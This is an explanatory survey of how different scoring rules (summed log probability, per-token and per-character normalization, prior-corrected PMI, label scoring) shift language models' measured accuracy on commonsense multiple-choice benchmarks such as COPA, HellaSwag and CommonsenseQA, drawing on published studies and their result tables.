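# How the scoring method changes measured commonsense reasoning in language models

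## Multiple-choice commonsense tests and the ways to score them

In language model research, commonsense reasoning means drawing the everyday inferences that people seldom spell out, such as that a glass dropped on stone will probably break. Researchers mostly measure it with multiple-choice benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, each with a few candidate answers, one of them correct. They usually report a single accuracy for each model, which is the share of questions on which the model's answer matches the answer key.

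COPA is one of the older benchmarks. In a typical item from Gordon's *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, the premise is "The man broke his toe," the question is what caused this, and the alternatives are "He got a hole in his sock" and "He dropped a hammer on his foot."

A person reads the two alternatives and picks the hammer. A language model, given some text, returns probabilities for the next word, and it can write by drawing words from those probabilities one after another. The scoring method is the rule an evaluator uses to turn this output into a choice such as "alternative 2". One evaluator compares how probable each alternative is as a continuation of the premise. Another prints both alternatives with letters and checks which letter the model produces. A third withholds the alternatives, lets the model write its own cause, and checks which alternative that cause resembles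 more. These methods may disagree, even for one model on one question. Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation*, call such a rule a "linking function", a term from psycholinguistics. They note that people too can give qualitatively different patterns of response when the experimenter changes the type of question.

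Commonsense tests use multiple choice largely because it is easy to grade. Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele (2012) explain in *SemEval-2012 Task 7* that they needed answers a program could mark, so they used multiple choice as a stand-in for the open-ended way readers imagine causes and consequences. In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021) prefer the format because accuracy is easy to compute reliably, while automatic measures for freely written answers track human judgment imperfectly.

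### What comes out of a model

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Causal models, such as the GPT family, learn to predict each token from the tokens before it. They give the i-th token the probability p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁), and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text. This product quickly becomes tiny, so evaluators add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. A token with probability 0.5 has a log probability of −0.69 and one with probability 0.01 has −4.61, so an answer made of those two tokens has −5.30. Values closer to zero mean more probable text.

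Masked models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, learn to predict hidden tokens from the words on both sides. To score a sentence with one, the evaluator hides each token in turn and records the probability the model assigns to the original token. The combined score is called the pseudo-likelihood. It differs from the probability of the sentence because each term is conditioned on all the other tokens. Scoring a sentence of n tokens this way takes n passes through the model, while a causal model needs only one (Peng, Li and Zhao, 2022, *Evaluate Confidence Instead of Perplexity for Zero-shot Commonsense Reasoning*).

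*ELECTRA* (2020) trains a replaced-token model using two networks. A small generator fills masked positions with its own tokens, and a discriminator labels every token in the result as real or replaced. The generator learns by ordinary maximum likelihood and gets no reward when the discriminator is wrong. After training, the researchers discard the generator and keep the discriminator, which gives each token a separate probability of being original. In a causal or masked model, by contrast, the probabilities of all the words in the vocabulary sum to 1 at each position, so a sensible word can score low just because several other words would also be sensible. Peng and colleagues start from this difference.

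The distinction between base and instruction-tuned models cuts across these objectives. A base model has learned only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow requests, so it tends to answer a question where a base model might just as easily continue with another question. This difference affects which scoring methods work. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, treats a lettered list of options as an unnatural input for a pure next-token predictor and recommends letting evaluators score each option separately for smaller base models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, follows the standard by running every base model both ways and keeping the better result. This is reasonable, but it means two numbers in the same column can come from different scoring methods.

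With instruction-tuned models, evaluators more often let the model write a response and then search the text for its answer, which means they must also choose how to extract it. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) uses this method for the science benchmark ARC. When the model reasons at length before answering, the evaluation applies two extraction rules, one strict and one flexible.

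### The tests

Several benchmarks present a situation and ask which answer goes with it. COPA has 1,000 such questions, some about causes and some about results. Gordon and colleagues split them evenly into a development set and a test set.

*A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues, 2016) presents the Story Cloze Test, which gives a four-sentence story and two possible last sentences. In one story, Karen goes to a thrilling concert with her new roommate. She befriends the roommate in one ending and hates her in the other. The workers who wrote the endings had to make each one sensible on its own, so that choosing between them would require the story.

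Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) built the questions in *SWAG* from video captions. The correct ending is the real next caption, and the three wrong ones come from a language model. To remove wrong endings that could be recognized by their style, they sampled 1,023 candidates per caption, trained classifiers to tell real endings from generated ones, and repeatedly replaced easily detected endings with harder ones. They call this adversarial filtering. After BERT came close to human accuracy on SWAG, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) used the same method with a stronger generator and filter to build *HellaSwag*, and added passages from the how-to site WikiHow.

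This history matters for scoring by probability because a language model wrote the wrong endings, and one of SWAG's filters used text length and perplexity, a measure that rises as the average log probability per token falls. The SWAG team avoided beam search, a way of generating high-probability text, because the low perplexity of its output would have made the fake endings easy to detect.

Other benchmarks pose an explicit question. For *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) showed crowd workers three related concepts from ConceptNet, a graph of everyday facts, and had them write a question that only one of the three would answer. One question is where on a river a person could catch water in an upright cup, and the options are waterfall, bridge, valley, pebble and mountain. *SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) covers motives, feelings and reactions. Some of its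 wrong answers are right answers to a different question about the same situation, which keeps right and wrong answers similar in style. *Cosmos QA* (Huang, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) has questions about paragraphs from personal blogs. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) assembled ARC from school science exams in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* ARC requires more specialized knowledge, though evaluators often group it with the commonsense tests. Its Challenge part contains the questions that both a text-search program and a word-association program got wrong.

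In the last two benchmarks, the competing texts are nearly identical. *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) pairs a practical goal with two solutions, which differ by only one or two words in roughly 60% of the pairs. For example, the correct way to make an outdoor pillow is to blow into a trash bag, and the wrong way is to blow into a tin can. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) uses sentences with a blank and two names or nouns that could fill it. In one example, Robert got up at nine and Samuel at six, and the model must choose which of them had less time to get ready for school. WinoGrande's test answers are not public, so researchers report results on its 1,267 validation questions (*WinoWhat*, 2025), where one percentage point is about 13 questions.

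| Test | Options | Chance | Typical length of an option | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 2 | 50% | One sentence, 5 to 8 words in published examples | Gordon and colleagues |
| Story Cloze | 2 | 50% | One sentence, 4 to 8 words in published examples | Mostafazadeh and colleagues |
| SWAG | 4 | 25% | One verb phrase, mostly 6 to 11 words in published examples | Zellers and colleagues |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 25% | 13 tokens (video captions) or 41 (WikiHow) | Zellers and colleagues |
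| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 20% | 1.5 tokens | Talmor and colleagues |
| Social IQa | 3 | 33.3% | 3.6 tokens | Sap and colleagues |
| Cosmos QA | 4 | 25% | About 8 tokens | Huang and colleagues |
| PIQA | 2 | 50% | 21.3 words | Bisk and colleagues |
| WinoGrande | 2 | 50% | A name or noun, inside a sentence of 15 to 30 words | Sakaguchi and colleagues |
| ARC | 3 to 5, usually 4 | About 25% | 4.9 words (Challenge) or 3.7 (Easy) | Clark and colleagues |

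For Cosmos QA, Huang and colleagues replaced a wrong answer with "None of the above" in a random 70% of their validated questions, and it is the correct answer in 6.7% of the full set. The phrase means nothing without the other options, and *OLMES* lists this as an absolute limit of scoring options one by one.

### A map of the scoring methods

Two questions sort the methods. Are the other options in the model's input? And is the output a probability, a text or a verdict, meaning a direct rating of a token or an answer as genuine or plausible? Applied to the broken toe, the main methods look like this:

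| Method | What the model receives | Output | How the choice follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ranking | The premise with one alternative at a time | Probability | The more probable alternative wins |
| Prior-corrected score | Each alternative with the premise, then without it | Probability | The alternative that gains most from the premise wins |
| Semantic voting | The premise and question only | Text | Each sampled answer votes for the alternative closest in meaning |
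| Non-Replacement Confidence | The premise with one alternative at a time | Verdict on each token | The text whose tokens look most original wins |
| Trained plausibility scorer | The premise with one alternative at a time | Verdict on the answer | The higher score wins |
| Label scoring | Both alternatives, with letters | Probability | The more probable letter wins |
| Prompted selection | Both alternatives, with letters | Text | A program or a person reads the choice from the reply |

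An evaluator can give the model each answer option separately and compare the scores afterwards. *OLMES* calls this the cloze formulation when the scores are probabilities. If the prompt lists all the options together, the model compares them itself, and the option letters and their order become part of the input. *OLMES* calls this the multiple-choice formulation when the evaluator scores the option labels.

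Some scoring methods are harder to classify. Tsvilodub and colleagues also had models rate each option on a five-point scale, then averaged the five ratings, weighting each by its probability. The resulting score is a verdict computed from probabilities. Another of their methods scores each option by the similarity between a vector representing the prompt and a vector representing the option.

Likelihood ranking is older than the large models that made it common. Mostafazadeh and colleagues suggested in 2016 that a story-generating model could be tested on their benchmark by comparing the log-likelihoods of the two endings. Talmor and colleagues ran two versions of this type of baseline on CommonsenseQA. The first attached each answer to the question. The second rewrote common kinds of question as statements, so that a question about what is usually next to a door became "Wall is usually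 next to a door". This second version is an early form of statement ranking, in which the evaluator turns each question and option into a declarative sentence and picks the one with the lowest perplexity.

### The scored segment

Methods that add up token scores can also differ in which tokens they count. The counted tokens, called the scored segment, can be the question, the answer or both. In "The man broke his toe because he dropped a hammer on his foot", the question segment is the part about the toe and the answer segment the part about the hammer.

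With a causal model, scoring only the option y after the question x gives log p(y | x), the sum of the log probabilities of the option's tokens, each conditioned on all the tokens before it. Scoring the question and option together gives log p(x) + log p(y | x). The question comes first and is the same for every option, so log p(x) adds the same amount to each total and doesn't change the ranking. The two methods can rank the options differently if the evaluator divides by the number of tokens and the options differ in length.

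Scoring the question alone measures how well its words fit each option. Masked and replaced-token models can be scored this way directly because they read in both directions. With a causal model, the evaluator has to put the option before the question, since otherwise the question's tokens get the same probabilities whichever option follows.

WinoGrande is harder to split into prompt and answer because the option sits in the middle of the sentence. Hoffmann and colleagues count everything from the filled blank onward as the answer. In their example, the prompt is "I got lost when the" and the scored text is "GPS got turned off". A causal model assigns "GPS" its probability before the deciding words "got turned off" appear, so scoring that word alone would not test the reasoning the item is meant to measure.

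### Three meanings of "discriminative"

Papers on commonsense scoring often contrast discriminative with generative selection, but "discriminative" can refer to quite different procedures. Peng and colleagues, who describe commonsense reasoning as "a discrimination rather than a generation", mean using a model trained to detect replaced tokens. ELECTRA's discriminator can do this without training on benchmark questions. It predicts whether each token was replaced, and the evaluator averages those predictions to score the option.

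A trained plausibility classifier is also discriminative, but it learns from the benchmark itself. Sap and colleagues join the context, the question and one answer into a single text, run it through a pretrained model, and take the output vector h at a special classifier token. A small added network turns this vector into a score, l = W₂ tanh(W₁h + b₁). A softmax then converts the scores of the three answers into probabilities that sum to 1, and training on about 33,000 questions raises the probability of the correct one. Bisk and colleagues score PIQA in much the same way. The resulting accuracy reflects both what the model learned in pretraining and what it learned from the benchmark's training questions. Hoffmann and colleagues avoid such training because the two are hard to separate.

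The third usage refers to a generative model that is given all the options in its prompt and asked to pick one. It needs no added network or training on the benchmark, and it outputs an ordinary next token or piece of text. Label scoring and prompted selection both fit this usage. A finding that "discriminative" selection beats likelihood ranking could therefore involve a different model, different training or only a different prompt.

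## Ranking answers by likelihood, and the effect of answer length

Evaluators like likelihood ranking because they don't have to search a written reply for the answer, and because a model's scores are the same on every run. Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues give both reasons in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) for using it to test open models on university mathematics. But the method needs the model's log probabilities, and Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) that many commercial interfaces do not return them. Raimondi and colleagues had to ask GPT-5 and other closed models to pick from answers listed in the prompt instead.

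The main difficulty is that answer options seldom have the same number of tokens. Evaluators adjust for length in several ways, and the choice of method can change which answer ranks highest.

### From token probabilities to a score

For an option y, made of m tokens y₁ to yₘ, that follows the question x, the summed log probability is:

S = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

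Biderman and colleagues describe a way to compute S without having the model generate any text. The evaluator joins the question and the option, drops the option's last token (nothing after it needs predicting) and runs the rest through the model. The model returns a probability distribution for the next token at every position. The evaluator then looks up the log probability of each token in the option and adds these up.

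The other scores divide S by some measure of length. Dividing by m gives the average log probability per token, S/m. Dividing by the number of bytes B gives the average per byte, S/B. In plain English text, each letter, space or punctuation mark takes one byte of storage.

Perplexity is exp(−S/m), so picking the option with the lowest perplexity is the same as picking the one with the highest average log-probability per token. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces models' knowledge back to their training data, uses exp(S/m), the geometric mean of the token probabilities. This is the reciprocal of perplexity, so it produces the same ranking. Perplexity per byte is exp(−S/B), and *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026) gives the formula for the related measure of bits per byte, −S/(B log 2). Both would rank options exactly as the average per byte does.

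### An example with three different winners

Suppose the question is where to bathe a large dog. Below are three options and the summed log probability a model gives each, using invented numbers.

| Option | Tokens | Bytes | Sum | Average per token | Average per byte | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 1 | 4 | **−4.0** | −4.00 | −1.00 | 54.6 |
| in a tub | 3 | 8 | −7.5 | **−2.50** | −0.94 | **12.2** |
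| swimming pool | 2 | 13 | −6.5 | −3.25 | **−0.50** | 25.8 |

The sink ranks first by the sum, the tub by the token average and the swimming pool by the byte average, even though the model's probabilities are the same in each case. Only the token average ranks the sensible answer first here, but with different numbers the sum or the byte average could have done so instead.

Counting the space before an option as part of its length can also change the ranking. In a prompt, a space usually separates the option from the text before it, and *OLMES* specifies that evaluators should count this space. The lengths in the example then become 5, 9 and 14 bytes, and the averages −0.80, −0.83 and −0.46. The swimming pool still scores highest, but the sink now scores higher than the tub, so the answer would have changed if those two were the only options.

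### Why the sum favors short answers and the average can favor long ones

A log probability is never above zero, so each added token lowers an option's total log probability or leaves it unchanged. If one option is the beginning of another, as "a tub" is of "a tub of hot water", the shorter one never scores lower, because its probability includes the probability of every longer text that begins with it.

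When the options have different wording, a long but predictable one can still beat a short and surprising one, but the handicap grows quickly with length. If tokens have a log probability of −2.0 on average, an ending four tokens longer than its rival scores 8 units lower from length alone, which makes it about 3,000 times less probable. Raimondi and colleagues give the example of a question about the stationary points of a function, with options including "(0,0)" and "no stationary points". The short option is correct there, so the bias would help the model, but it would hurt on questions where the correct option is longer.

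Dividing the sum by the number of tokens removes the automatic penalty on longer answers but can favor them instead. A new token raises an option's average whenever its log probability is above the average so far, which is often true of tokens late in an answer. Hoffmann and colleagues found that longer answers tended to get higher token averages on PIQA, Social IQa and WinoGrande, to varying degrees. They attribute this to later tokens being easier to predict because they have more text before them. Suppose the four tokens of an answer have log probabilities of −5, −2, −1 and −1. From the first token to the fourth, the sum falls from −5 to −9, while the average rises from −5 to −2.25. An option that ends in a string of predictable words can therefore score higher than a shorter one.

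The byte average is also biased toward long words that are easy to predict. "Swimming pool" wins in the example because its middling sum is divided by 13 bytes.

### What the evaluation harness reports

Many published accuracies come from the Language Model Evaluation Harness, an open-source program maintained by the research group EleutherAI. It reports two accuracies for multiple-choice tests. "acc" comes from ranking options by the sum, and "acc_norm" from ranking them by the sum divided by the option's length, nominally in bytes. *Beyond Metrics* (2024), a comparison of evaluation programs, reports that the harness actually counts characters. The two counts agree for plain English text but differ for accented letters, which usually take two bytes, and for Chinese characters, which mostly take three.

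The harness leaves out the token average, although GPT-3's developers used it for most of their tests. EleutherAI objects that this average depends on the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. In the example, a second model could give every piece of text the same probability as the first but have a tokenizer that splits "swimming" into "swim" and "ming". The sum for "swimming pool" would still be −6.5 and its byte average still −0.50. Its token average, however, would be −6.5/3, or −2.17, which is higher than the tub's −2.50. Scored by token average, the two models would therefore give different answers despite assigning the same probabilities.

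*OLMES* considers this objection irrelevant because an evaluator only ranks the options of one question within one model, where the tokenizer is fixed. That is true of each ranking, but benchmark accuracies are largely meant for comparing models, and the models' tokenizers can add a difference in accuracy that is unrelated to what the models have learned.

*OLMES* raises a stronger objection to dividing by characters. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, both answers are single tokens, but "yes" has one more character than "no". If both have a log probability of −0.70, dividing by characters gives −0.23 for "yes" and −0.35 for "no", so "yes" wins only because it is longer. Some models score slightly higher on BoolQ this way, but *OLMES* calls that an accidental side effect and prescribes the plain sum of token log probabilities for the test.

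Length normalization matters little when the options are single letters, as *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, notes about some of its prompts. In its other prompts, the answer is the letter and the full text of the option, so answer lengths can differ a great deal.

The names of the scores also cause confusion. Raimondi and colleagues ran their tests with the harness and report "normalized accuracy", but the formula they print divides by the number of tokens, which the harness's own normalized score does not do, so it is unclear which method produced their results. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026), which introduces a new model design, also divides by the number of tokens, using its own evaluation program. It reports accuracy both with and without normalization so that readers don't treat either figure as definitive when the options differ in length. Reporting both needs no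 extra run, because both scores come from the same pass through the model.

### How much accuracy changes

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, compared the sum and the token average on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, without giving it any solved examples. These are their results for the largest version, with 175 billion parameters:

| Test | Sum | Average per token | Change |
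|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 57.6% | 77.2% | +19.6 |
| Story Cloze | 79.3% | 83.1% | +3.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 40.2% | 43.2% | +3.0 |
| COPA | 85.2% | 82.8% | −2.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | −3.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5% | 67.0% | −6.5 |

Both columns use the same model and prompts, so the differences between them come entirely from dividing by the number of tokens. GPT-3 scores higher on HellaSwag with the average and on ARC-Easy with the sum, so an evaluator could make the model look better on either benchmark by choosing the scoring method.

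The choice between the sum and the average also affects how much a model seems to gain from size. On HellaSwag, the average scores 6.9 points higher than the sum for the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, and the gap grows with each larger version. From the smallest of the four versions to the largest, the score rises by 23.1 points with the sum and 35.8 with the average. On CommonsenseQA, the average scores 2.8 points higher than the sum for the smallest version but 3.6 points lower for the largest.

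*OLMES* tested 15 later open base models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, with five solved examples in the prompt. The table gives the mean accuracy over all 15.

| Test | Sum | Average per token | Average per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 57.5% | 73.0% | 74.5% |
| Social IQa | 51.5% | 56.2% | 57.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.7% | 46.4% | 47.3% |
| PIQA | 76.8% | 77.3% | 77.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 77.0% | 76.5% | 78.7% |
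| CommonsenseQA | 66.6% | 65.3% | 67.6% |

The scoring method still has a large effect on HellaSwag with the newer models. Llama 3 70B, the strongest of the 15, scores 70.3% with the sum and 87.1% with the token average. On ARC-Easy, the sum's advantage has shrunk from 6.5 points for GPT-3 to half a point here. The two studies used different models, prompts and numbers of solved examples, so any of these could have caused the drop.

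The two kinds of average mostly give similar results. *OLMES* observes that they differ little when answers are fairly long or similar in length. They differ most on CommonsenseQA, where a typical option has one or two tokens. Dividing by the number of tokens is a crude correction for such short options, because it halves the score of a two-token option but doesn't change that of a one-token option.

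Averages over 15 models can hide large effects on individual models. OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gets 69.0% on CommonsenseQA by the sum, and its updated version, OLMo-7B-0424, gets 71.6%. By the token average, the original gets 67.9% and the update only 59.0%. A developer would conclude from the sum that the update had helped a little, and from the token average that it had done serious damage. The 2.6-point gain is small for a test of 1,221 questions, but the 8.9-point drop is large.

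### Choosing a normalization for each test

*OLMES* deals with this by fixing one scoring rule per test. It uses the character average for HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQa and ARC-Easy, and a prior-corrected score for CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge. For WinoGrande it uses the plain sum, because normalization wouldn't change which option ranks higher. It places each name in the prompt and scores only the words after the blank, which are the same for both options, so any normalization divides both sums by the same number. Hoffmann and colleagues include the name in the scored segment, so length can still matter in their version of the test.

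Fixing the scoring rule in advance lowers accuracy by at most 1.1 points, averaged over the 15 models, compared with picking the best normalization for each model afterwards. Other researchers have adopted the scheme. For instance, *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) assigns the same normalizations to these tests.

*OLMES* chose its rules largely by which gave the highest accuracy, but higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean better measurement. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) raises this point and uses other criteria: whether a model's scores rise steadily during training, whether they are clearly above chance, and whether they rank models in the same order from one stage of training to the next. Its main experiment covers 26 models of 2 billion parameters, each trained on Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish text. Character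 normalization did better than both the plain sum and a prior-corrected score, but it won only 55% of its paired comparisons, and the experiment didn't test the token average. On this evidence, character normalization is only a sensible default.

Qian and colleagues also report that two evaluation set-ups ranked the same six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.6. But normalization was only one of five differences between the set-ups. They also differed in whether the prompt included the answer options, in whether the score was accuracy or a probability, and in how the researchers rescaled and combined the results of different tests, so the reversal doesn't show what normalization does by itself.

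The best normalization may also depend on how a model was trained. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), a study of very small models fine-tuned for multiple-choice tests, found that dividing by the number of characters often beat dividing by the number of tokens on HellaSwag and PIQA. Dividing by tokens was often better for some of the scores from models trained to write the letter of the answer. A rule that works for base models may therefore need rechecking after fine-tuning.

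### The design-choice study

Hoffmann and colleagues tested how much a commonsense score depends on decisions unrelated to common sense. Using a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Gopher family, they varied the score function, the prompt format and the scored segment. The score function was the sum, the token average (which they call cross-entropy) or a prior-corrected score. Changes to the prompt format included adding "[Question]" and "[Answer]" tags and, for Social IQa and PIQA, rewriting questions as statements. They scored either the answer alone or the question and answer together.

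Accuracy ranged from 50.8% with the worst set-up to 70.5% with the best on HellaSwag, from 62.5% to 78.7% on PIQA, from 43.9% to 48.5% on Social IQa and from 59.7% to 62.0% on WinoGrande. The researchers changed one kind of decision at a time, so they treat these gaps as a lower bound on the possible variation. The WinoGrande range is too narrow, since the same model scored 64.6% on that test in their main results.

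These gaps reflect all three kinds of decision, so they don't isolate the effect of length normalization. However, the researchers report that the score function mattered most overall. The token average gave the highest accuracy on most of the tests, though the sum was slightly better on WinoGrande. For Social IQa, rewriting the questions as statements made the largest difference. On PIQA, the prior correction is a more likely source of the 16-point gap than length. The 15 models in *OLMES* gain only half a point on PIQA when the token average replaces the sum, while the prior-corrected score gives accuracy more than 12 points below both.

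Shwartz and colleagues reported in 2020 that GPT-2 scored 41.1% on Social IQa, and 47.5% when they added statements from COMET, a model that generates commonsense facts. In a side experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues changed only the evaluation and got 46.7% from GPT-2 with no added facts. They single out the choice of which text segment to score as a particularly important reason for the difference. When they supplied such facts to their own models, accuracy barely changed. Much of the apparent benefit of the extra knowledge may therefore have come from a weak baseline.

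### Does it matter if length does not predict the right answer?

Hoffmann and colleagues knew that their preferred score tends to favor longer answers, but they argue that this does not change their results because they found no correlation between an answer's length and its correctness on their four tests. Consistent with this, a baseline that always chose the longest option did about as well as guessing.

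The finding rules out one way that accuracy on these four tests could be inflated. If right answers were usually longer than wrong ones, a model could gain points from the token average without understanding anything.

Even when length is unrelated to correctness, a preference for length adds noise to the scores. It makes some wrong choices right and some right choices wrong, and a model that is right more often than not has more right choices to lose. Its measured accuracy is therefore probably too low. HellaSwag suggests how large the loss can be. Length doesn't predict the right ending there, yet GPT-3 scores almost 20 points lower when the sum gives short endings an advantage. The loss may also differ between models, since their length biases may differ, and this would distort comparisons. The finding that length is unrelated to correctness covers only four tests, so anyone who uses the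 token average on another benchmark would need to check the lengths again, for example by running the longest-option baseline.

### Why dividing by length works

For a long time, evaluators divided likelihood scores by answer length mainly because it raised accuracy. Holtzman and colleagues remark that earlier work gave little explanation beyond the intuition that longer texts need compensation, and they offer two explanations that could both be true.

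One reason long answers can score too low is that a language model spreads some probability at each step over tokens that make no sense in context, which leaves too little for the sensible ones. If a tenth of the probability goes to such tokens at every step, each token of an option loses about 0.1 from its log probability. A 40-token ending then loses about 4.2 and a 10-token ending about 1.1, although neither should be penalized. Dividing by the number of tokens makes the loss about 0.1 for both, so it cancels out of the comparison. Adding 0.1 per token to the sum would cancel it too, but division also shrinks the part of the sum that reflects real improbability. This could be why division sometimes favors long answers too much.

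The other explanation is that an option's length roughly indicates how improbable the option is without any question. The usual methods of building a token vocabulary produce tokens of roughly similar frequency, and human language seems to spread information fairly evenly over a text. An option of m tokens would then have an unconditional log probability of about −c × m, for some constant c. Dividing by m would therefore amount to comparing the option's log probability with and without the question. The prior-corrected score makes that comparison directly, by subtraction.

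If averaging helped on HellaSwag mainly because length stands in for an option's prior probability, correcting for that probability directly should help too. For the largest GPT-3, the direct correction lowers accuracy by about four points compared with the sum, while averaging raises it by almost 20. Length must therefore matter for some other reason, at least on this test.

Holtzman and colleagues suggest that whether it works better to sum or average token log-probabilities depends on how a test's answers are written. Many of HellaSwag's machine-written wrong endings stay on topic but are odd in themselves, so picking the right ending depends more on whether it is coherent as a piece of text than on how well it fits the story. The average per token measures that coherence reasonably well. Many right answers in ARC-Easy are stock phrases of school science, such as the statement that clouds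 form when ocean water evaporates and condenses in the air. The sum gives higher scores to phrases that are probable in their own right, which often leads to the correct option on ARC-Easy. Holtzman and colleagues base this explanation on reading examples from the two tests, not on an experiment.

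## Correcting for how common an answer is

An option can have a low probability because it uses rare words, not only because it is long. A model can therefore give a right answer a low score just because it would have phrased that answer differently. Holtzman and colleagues call this problem surface form competition. Their remedy is the prior-corrected score, which subtracts the log probability the option has without the question.

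### Whirlpool baths and bathtubs

Their main example comes from CommonsenseQA: "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" The options they show are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A person compares the four and picks the whirlpool bath. A causal model spreads its probability over every possible text, and a lot of it goes to "Bathtub" and "A bathtub", which are not among the options. Because the total is fixed, probability given to "bathtub" is unavailable to "whirlpool bath". The right option can then score lower than "puddle" even if the model gives a high total probability to baths of some kind.

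*What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) gives an example with a three-word vocabulary. Asked who barks, the model assigns 0.3 to "dog", 0.3 to "puppy" and 0.4 to "cat". If the options are "dog" and "cat", likelihood ranking picks "cat", even though the two words for dogs have a combined probability of 0.6.

Rewording an answer option can change which option a model chooses. Holtzman and colleagues report that GPT-3, when asked which North American country has the most people, ranks "USA" above "Canada" but "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

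### The prior-corrected score

The correction comes from pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of how much more probable one thing becomes given another. For a question x and an option y:

PMI(x, y) = log p(y | x) − log p(y)

By Bayes' rule, this also equals log p(x | y) − log p(x). The question is the same for every option, so log p(x) doesn't affect the ranking, and the option with the highest PMI is the one that makes the question most probable. This method scores only the question's text, so different wordings of the answer no longer compete for probability.

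In practice, p(y) is hard to estimate. GPT-2 and GPT-3 did not learn to give probabilities for fragments without any context, and Holtzman and colleagues found that these estimates varied wildly. They therefore compute the second term after a short neutral prompt, usually the last words of the full prompt. For COPA this can be "because", and for CommonsenseQA it is "? the answer is:". They call the result domain-conditional PMI:

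score(y) = log p(y | x) − log p(y | neutral prompt)

The equivalence with scoring the question still holds if every term is conditioned on the same domain. With a real causal model, the equivalence is only approximate, because the model's probabilities when the answer comes first may not be consistent with its probabilities when the question comes first.

Here are the options for bathing a large dog again, with invented log probabilities for the neutral prompt:

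| Option | After the question | After the neutral prompt | Prior-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | −4.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| in a tub | −7.5 | −7.0 | −0.5 |
| swimming pool | −6.5 | −9.5 | **+3.0** |

The question makes the swimming pool about 20 times more probable than it was (e³ ≈ 20) and the other two options less probable. The tub now scores higher than the sink, but the swimming pool scores highest by a wide margin. The score measures how much the question changes an option's probability, so an option that was very improbable without the question can score highest without being the best answer.

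The correction also removes much of the effect of option length. Both terms cover the same tokens, so the end of a long option adds nothing to the score if it is equally predictable with and without the question.

### What the correction did for GPT-3

These results are for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without solved examples. OpenBookQA, which was not in the earlier comparison, consists of elementary science questions with four options.

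| Test | Sum | Prior-corrected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2% | 58.0% | +24.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 66.7% | +5.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 40.2% | 45.5% | +5.3 |
| Story Cloze | 79.3% | 84.0% | +4.7 |
| COPA | 85.2% | 89.2% | +4.0 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6% | 53.5% | −4.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5% | 63.3% | −10.2 |

Holtzman and colleagues tested 16 sets of questions, including some on sentiment and topic classification. The prior-corrected score was best or tied for best on 87% of them with the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and on 62.5% with the largest GPT-3. Adding solved examples to the prompt also reduced its advantage. With four examples, the largest model's gain on CommonsenseQA was 2.9 points, about half its gain without examples.

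The correction fails most clearly on HellaSwag, where it scores almost 24 points below the token average. HellaSwag's odd wrong endings and ARC-Easy's stock phrases make an option's prior probability a clue to whether it is right, and subtracting the prior removes that clue. The correction also fails on a third dataset, BoolQ, where the best method was to ignore the passage and question and pick the answer with the higher prior. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that BoolQ's questions needed more reasoning than GPT-2 or GPT-3 could manage.

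### Reversing cause and effect

COPA allows a more direct test of the theory, because each item joins a cause and an effect with "because" or "so". In the usual order, the prompt is "The bar closed because", and the evaluator scores the options "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". For a version called COPA Flipped, Holtzman and colleagues put the options first and switched the connecting word. The prompts are then "It was crowded so" and "It was 3 AM so", and the evaluator scores "the bar closed" after each.

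With the largest GPT-3, the sum, the token average and the prior-corrected score all reach 83.6% on COPA Flipped. They must match because the scored text is identical for both options, so dividing by its token count or subtracting its prior can't change which option wins. The unconditional method, which scores the text given only the connecting word, gets exactly 50% because it compares two identical numbers.

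Holtzman and colleagues infer that competition is the main reason the sum and the average are less accurate than the prior-corrected score on ordinary COPA. The results support this only weakly. If it were the main reason, flipping the items should raise the sum's accuracy to about that of the prior-corrected score. Averaged over the eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, the sum's accuracy rises only from 71.9% to 72.7%, while the prior-corrected score gets 74.8% on ordinary COPA. For the largest model, the sum's accuracy falls by 1.6 points. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the flipped sentences are less natural, which could be hiding part of the gain.

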